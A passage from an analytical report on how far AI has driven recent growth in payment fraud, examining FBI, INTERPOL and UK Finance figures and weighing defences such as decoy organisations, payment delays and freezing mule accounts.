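Losses grew fastest in 2021 and 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT came out. Growth of 26% therefore doesn't need a new explanation, although AI may have kept up growth that would otherwise have slowed.

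The 2025 figures include 22,364 complaints tagged "AI related" (2.2% of the total), with losses of $893 million (4.3%). The tag only means that the complaint refers to AI. It could therefore be applied to a complaint about shares in a fake AI company even if people wrote every message in the scam, and it leaves out victims who never suspected they were talking to a chatbot. The FBI itself mentions such unsuspecting victims when it discusses investment scams, where tagged complaints made up $632 million of the $8.6 billion in losses.

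Even if all the losses tagged as involving AI were new in 2025 and none would have happened without it, they would explain only about a fifth of the $4.3 billion increase. AI could have caused more of the increase only through cases in which nobody mentioned it, which can't be counted from complaints.

The tag is also more likely to capture AI use that victims notice. It covers 7% of the losses from investment scams, which often use fake videos of celebrities, but only 1% of the losses from business email compromise ($30 million of $3.05 billion). A well-written email doesn't look machine-written, so the low share is weak evidence of how many fraudsters used AI.

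Investment scams account for almost half of the increase in total losses. Most of the money lost to them went into cryptocurrency schemes, which the FBI attributes largely to the groups behind the Southeast Asian scam compounds. AI still mostly assists the workers in those compounds. Losses from investment scams had already grown by $2 billion in 2024.

### Interpol's 55%

INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026) describes a survey of police and other agencies in 36 countries. Asked about AI in the cases they had seen, 47% answered "occasionally" and 8% "frequently". In August 2026 INTERPOL (2026) announced, based on this survey, that AI was "enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes across Africa", but the 55% is a share of the answers, from about 20 countries, and not of the crimes.

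The difference is large. If "occasionally" meant one case in 20 and "frequently" meant half, and every country had the same number of cases, AI would have played a part in about 6.5% of cases. The survey can't show whether the real share is higher or lower. The agencies may also have missed some AI-generated material, because few of them have staff trained to recognise it.

INTERPOL also reports that losses to cybercrime in Africa rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025, and attributes the rise mainly to AI-assisted scams, stolen credentials and automated deception. It credits the loss figures to a Microsoft report. The number of identified victims rose from 35,000 to 87,000, so the average loss stayed at about $5,500. More victims could mean more crime or better reporting. INTERPOL estimates that the real damage in 2025 was at least $5 billion, about ten times the reported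 losses. If the damage had been $5 billion in both years, an increase in the reported share from 4% to 10% would account for the whole rise in reported losses.

### Britain had more attempts than extra losses

Payment fraud losses grew more slowly in Britain. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banks' trade body, puts them at £1.28 billion in 2025, up 4%, across 4.06 million cases, up 11%. According to Payment Expert (2026), losses from unauthorised fraud, mostly with stolen card details, fell by 5% to £703.4 million, while losses from authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal persuades the customer to send the money, rose by 19% to £576.4 million.

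Both trends continued in the first half of 2026. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that authorised fraud was up 22% on a year earlier and unauthorised fraud down 2%, with 17% fewer unauthorised cases. By contrast, Muncaster's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (2026) reports a record of more than 220,000 cases over the same months in the database of the fraud prevention body Cifas. The first count, from UK Finance, includes a case only if somebody lost money and treats each card or account as a separate case, whereas the Cifas database can include a loan application in a false name that the lender turned down.

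The type of fraud matters more than the total. UK Finance says losses from chief executive fraud, fake invoices and impersonation fell to record lows in 2025, while losses from purchase, investment and romance scams reached record highs. In the United States, losses from business email compromise rose by 10% that year. Fraudsters can use the same AI models against either country, so something else probably explains much of the difference, such as bank controls, customers' habits or how victims report fraud. The US figure comes from victims' complaints to the FBI and the UK figures come from UK Finance members' records, so they aren't directly comparable.

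Figures on fraud size give only mixed support to Talos's forecast of many small frauds. Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026), which covers payments that British customers make through apps linked to their bank accounts, reports more frequent, smaller cases in early 2026, with an average loss of £676. But the average loss from unauthorised fraud in Britain rose by about 18% in the first half of 2026. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) reports that the total value of payment fraud in Ireland rose by 27% in 2025 while the number of fraudulent payments barely changed.

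The supply of stolen cards hasn't grown much either. Recorded Future's *Annual Payment Fraud Intelligence Report* says criminals offered 142 million stolen card records for sale in 2025, 19% fewer than in 2024. They gave away about as many, 26% more than the year before, so the total was nearly flat. Recorded Future, which sells this kind of monitoring, counted the cards criminals posted, so its figures don't show whether they made more or less money from them than before.

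### Why a cheaper step may not lead to more crime

BioCatch, which sells fraud detection, wrote a foreword to the UK Finance report with its own data from nine British financial institutions. In 2025 it recorded 62% more scam attempts and 140% more phishing attempts, but only 16% more reported activity by money mules. Losses from authorised fraud rose by 19%, about as fast as mule activity and much more slowly than attempts. This would fit a situation in which attempts had become easy to make and mule accounts were the bottleneck. The evidence is only suggestive, because it covers a single year and BioCatch counts what its software detects, which may have improved at different rates for scams and mules.

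When gangs compete for the same victims, losses also grow more slowly than attempts. Suppose 1,000 people in a region would fall for a certain investment scam, and each can lose their savings only once. Each gang reaches a random 20% of them.

| Gangs | People who lose their savings | Average per gang |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 10 | 893 | 89 |
| 20 | 988 | 49 |

Ten gangs cause more than four times as much harm as one, even though each earns less than half as much as a single gang would. Doubling the number to twenty adds only 11% more victims. The crowded markets that forum members complain about may therefore reduce offenders' earnings long before they help the public.

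Defenders automate too. British banks say they stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025. The yearly changes imply that attempts rose by about 6% to £2.4 billion while the share stopped rose from 67% to 70%, so losses fell. If attempts doubled, banks would have to stop 85p of every £1 to keep losses at the 2025 level, and if attempts rose tenfold, they would have to stop 97p. Banks can keep pace with gradual growth, but a sudden jump would be much harder to handle.

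*How payments fraud is growing in scale and sophistication* (Beller, 2026) summarises Recorded Future's argument that standard kits help defenders as well as thieves, because they can make attacks easier to detect. One kit for stealing card details from online shops was behind 26% of the infections Recorded Future saw in 2025. Once investigators know its traces, they can look for them on every other shop. Agents that write new code for each attack would weaken this advantage, much as language models have already made social media bots harder to spot.

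AI may have made a difference even if total losses are flat, because better defences could have offset an increase in attempts. Cornish developed crime scripts to answer questions such as which defences are stopping crimes.

### Where Talos would interrupt a fraud

Cisco Talos matches a defence to each part of its seven-step script for business email compromise. It reports no trials of these defences, so readers have to judge their value from how they would work.

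One proposal is for defenders to create decoy organisations, such as a fake company or club with a website, officers and contact details that an agent will find while looking for victims. No honest person has a reason to write to these organisations, so a payment request sent there exposes the sender, and email providers can block that sender's other messages.

Decoys hurt large operations more than careful ones. If one in 100 of the organisations an agent finds is a decoy, a fraudster who researches 70 targets a week by hand has an even chance of writing to a decoy that week. A fraudster who sends 2,400 automated emails will almost certainly write to at least one. If the provider blocks each account as soon as it writes to a decoy, an account sends about 100 emails on average before it is blocked. At the earlier assumption of one success in 500 approaches, the fraudster would use up about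 five accounts for each payment. Sending accounts would then be the bottleneck, which helps only if replacing accounts is harder than doing the research. An agent could also learn to check targets against official registers before writing.

Talos also wants AI companies to look for repeated patterns of research and message-writing in the use of their models. It admits that a single malicious request is hard to tell from an ordinary business enquiry. Anthropic's reports show that companies catch some offenders this way, but companies can't see what people do with models running on their own computers. Such a model was enough for Czybik and colleagues to write tailored phishing emails.

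Email providers can act at delivery, Talos's preferred step, by slowing down or blocking an account that behaves strangely or suddenly sends a lot of mail. This limits volume, which agents make easy to produce, and works however good the emails are. However, a fraudster can spread the emails across many accounts, or send a single one from a supplier's hacked account.

Email is also a small part of the problem outside this particular fraud. UK Finance traced where authorised push payment fraud began in 2025:

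| Where the contact began | Share of cases | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|
| Online, such as on social media or marketplaces | 66% | 32% |
| Phone calls and texts | 17% | 28% |
| Email | 1% | 7% |
| Other or unknown | 16% | 32% |

Even a perfect email filter would have prevented at most 40% of the losses. Filtering can also work outside email, though. In a test, a large online platform detected 30% more fraudulent adverts when British banks shared intelligence with it, according to UK Finance.

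The last defence in the script is the victim's own organisation. Talos recommends purchase orders that somebody has to verify, and a delay before each payment. The sports club's treasurer made a similar check by phoning the chair. These measures slow every payment an honest organisation makes, and a small club may have nobody to do a second check.

### Delaying the payment

Banks can delay a payment even if the victim doesn't. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. A thief who uses agents to break in within three hours instead of three days gains little if the bank then holds the payment for three days.

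The power to delay payments isn't much use to banks until they have good detection, because delaying every payment that looks slightly odd would hold up too many honest ones. The Central Bank of Ireland says fraud affects about one payment in 10,000. At that rate, a detection system that caught every fraud and wrongly flagged only 1% of honest payments would delay about 100 honest payments for each fraudulent one. For half of the delays to be justified, the system could wrongly flag only about one honest payment in 10,000.

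It is hard to tell how much the British rule has helped. Authorised fraud rose by 19% in the rule's first full year, while losses from impersonation fell by 12%. That fall is encouraging because fake bank officials and police officers rely on rushing the victim, but UK Finance says these losses were already falling. Britain also began requiring banks to refund most victims of authorised fraud in the same month the rule took effect, so national totals combine the effects of both changes.

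The refund rule may make banks more willing to delay payments. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, so the receiving bank also has a reason to find mule accounts. But refunds don't take money from criminals. Victims got back 88% of eligible losses in the first year, and UK Finance complains that the gangs kept what they had stolen.

A delay does little for a victim who trusts the scammer more than the bank. In 2025 an FBI operation contacted 3,780 people who were being drawn into cryptocurrency investment scams, and 78% of them didn't know it was a scam. The agency estimates that the warnings saved them $226 million, or about $60,000 each, but this figure is much less certain than a count of frozen money because it depends on what they would otherwise have paid.

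Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, passed in January 2025, lets police order banks to restrict a person's transfers, cash withdrawals and credit if they reasonably believe that the person is about to send money to a scammer and can't be talked out of it. An order lasts up to 30 days and police can renew it. The law overrides an adult's decision about their own money, which is a serious drawback, and police may sometimes be wrong.

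The orders apply to one person at a time, so Singapore's total scam losses are a poor test of them. A better test would follow people who received an order to see how much money they still had and whether they sent it to the scammer after the order ended, because a scammer who has spent months winning someone's trust may wait until then.

### Freezing money that has already left

The best-documented results come from the FBI team that asks banks to freeze stolen transfers. In 2025 it took on 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion in attempted thefts and froze $679 million, or 58%. These were large transfers, averaging almost $300,000, and were reported early enough for the team to act, so the 58% is not an estimate of what banks could recover from all fraud. The frozen money equals about 3% of all losses reported that year.

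Freezing an account can protect later victims. In March 2025, an older buyer in Missouri sent over $1.3 million to a fraudulent account after receiving an email about a property purchase. The team had the account frozen. Its owner, also a scam victim, had instructions to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. A month later, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank knew about the freeze and contacted the city's bank, which recalled the transfer.

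The fraudsters apparently directed $6 million to a mule account that had been unusable for weeks. They may have been careless, or they may not have had a better account for a sum that size. Either way, blocking that one mule saved more money the second time than the first.

Thieves can respond by splitting the money. The FBI says a bank account takeover can now involve 50 or more simultaneous transfers to accounts at several banks. Freezing 50 accounts takes more work than freezing one, but the thief also needs 50 accounts. British banks reported disrupting 12,438 money mules in 2025 through UK Finance's intelligence unit.

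### Which defences outlast agents' mistakes

Agents are becoming more reliable, so defences that count on their mistakes will get weaker. A good test of a defence is whether it worked against a competent human fraudster. If it did, an agent that stops making mistakes shouldn't defeat it.

| Defence | What it relies on | If agents become reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for odd wording or a robotic voice | Agents' errors | Fails |
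| Asking a suspected bot an awkward question | Agents' errors | Fails |
| Decoy organisations | Agents believing what they read | Weakens |
| Detection by AI companies | Offenders using those companies' models | Still works |
| Limits on sending email | A limited supply of accounts | Still works |
| Phoning the supposed sender on a known number | The victim making the call | Still works |
| Delays and account restrictions | Banks or police noticing in time | Still works |
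| Freezing mule accounts | Quick reports and a limited supply of mules | Still works |

Defences in the last group can still fail for other reasons. A reliable agent could stay in contact with a victim throughout a 72-hour delay and rehearse with them the answers to the bank's questions. Delays on bank transfers also push criminals towards gift cards and cryptocurrency, so defences are then needed at the point where the victim buys the cards or moves money to an exchange.

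Honest customers may also weaken some bank controls by using AI agents. Banks can spot a thief partly by noticing that someone is using an account differently from its owner, for example in how they type or move through the app. Recorded Future warns that letting AI agents shop for people will make disputed payments harder to investigate. An account run by a customer's own agent may look much like one taken over by a criminal's agent, and a bank that can't tell them apart will have to either delay more honest payments or let more thefts through.
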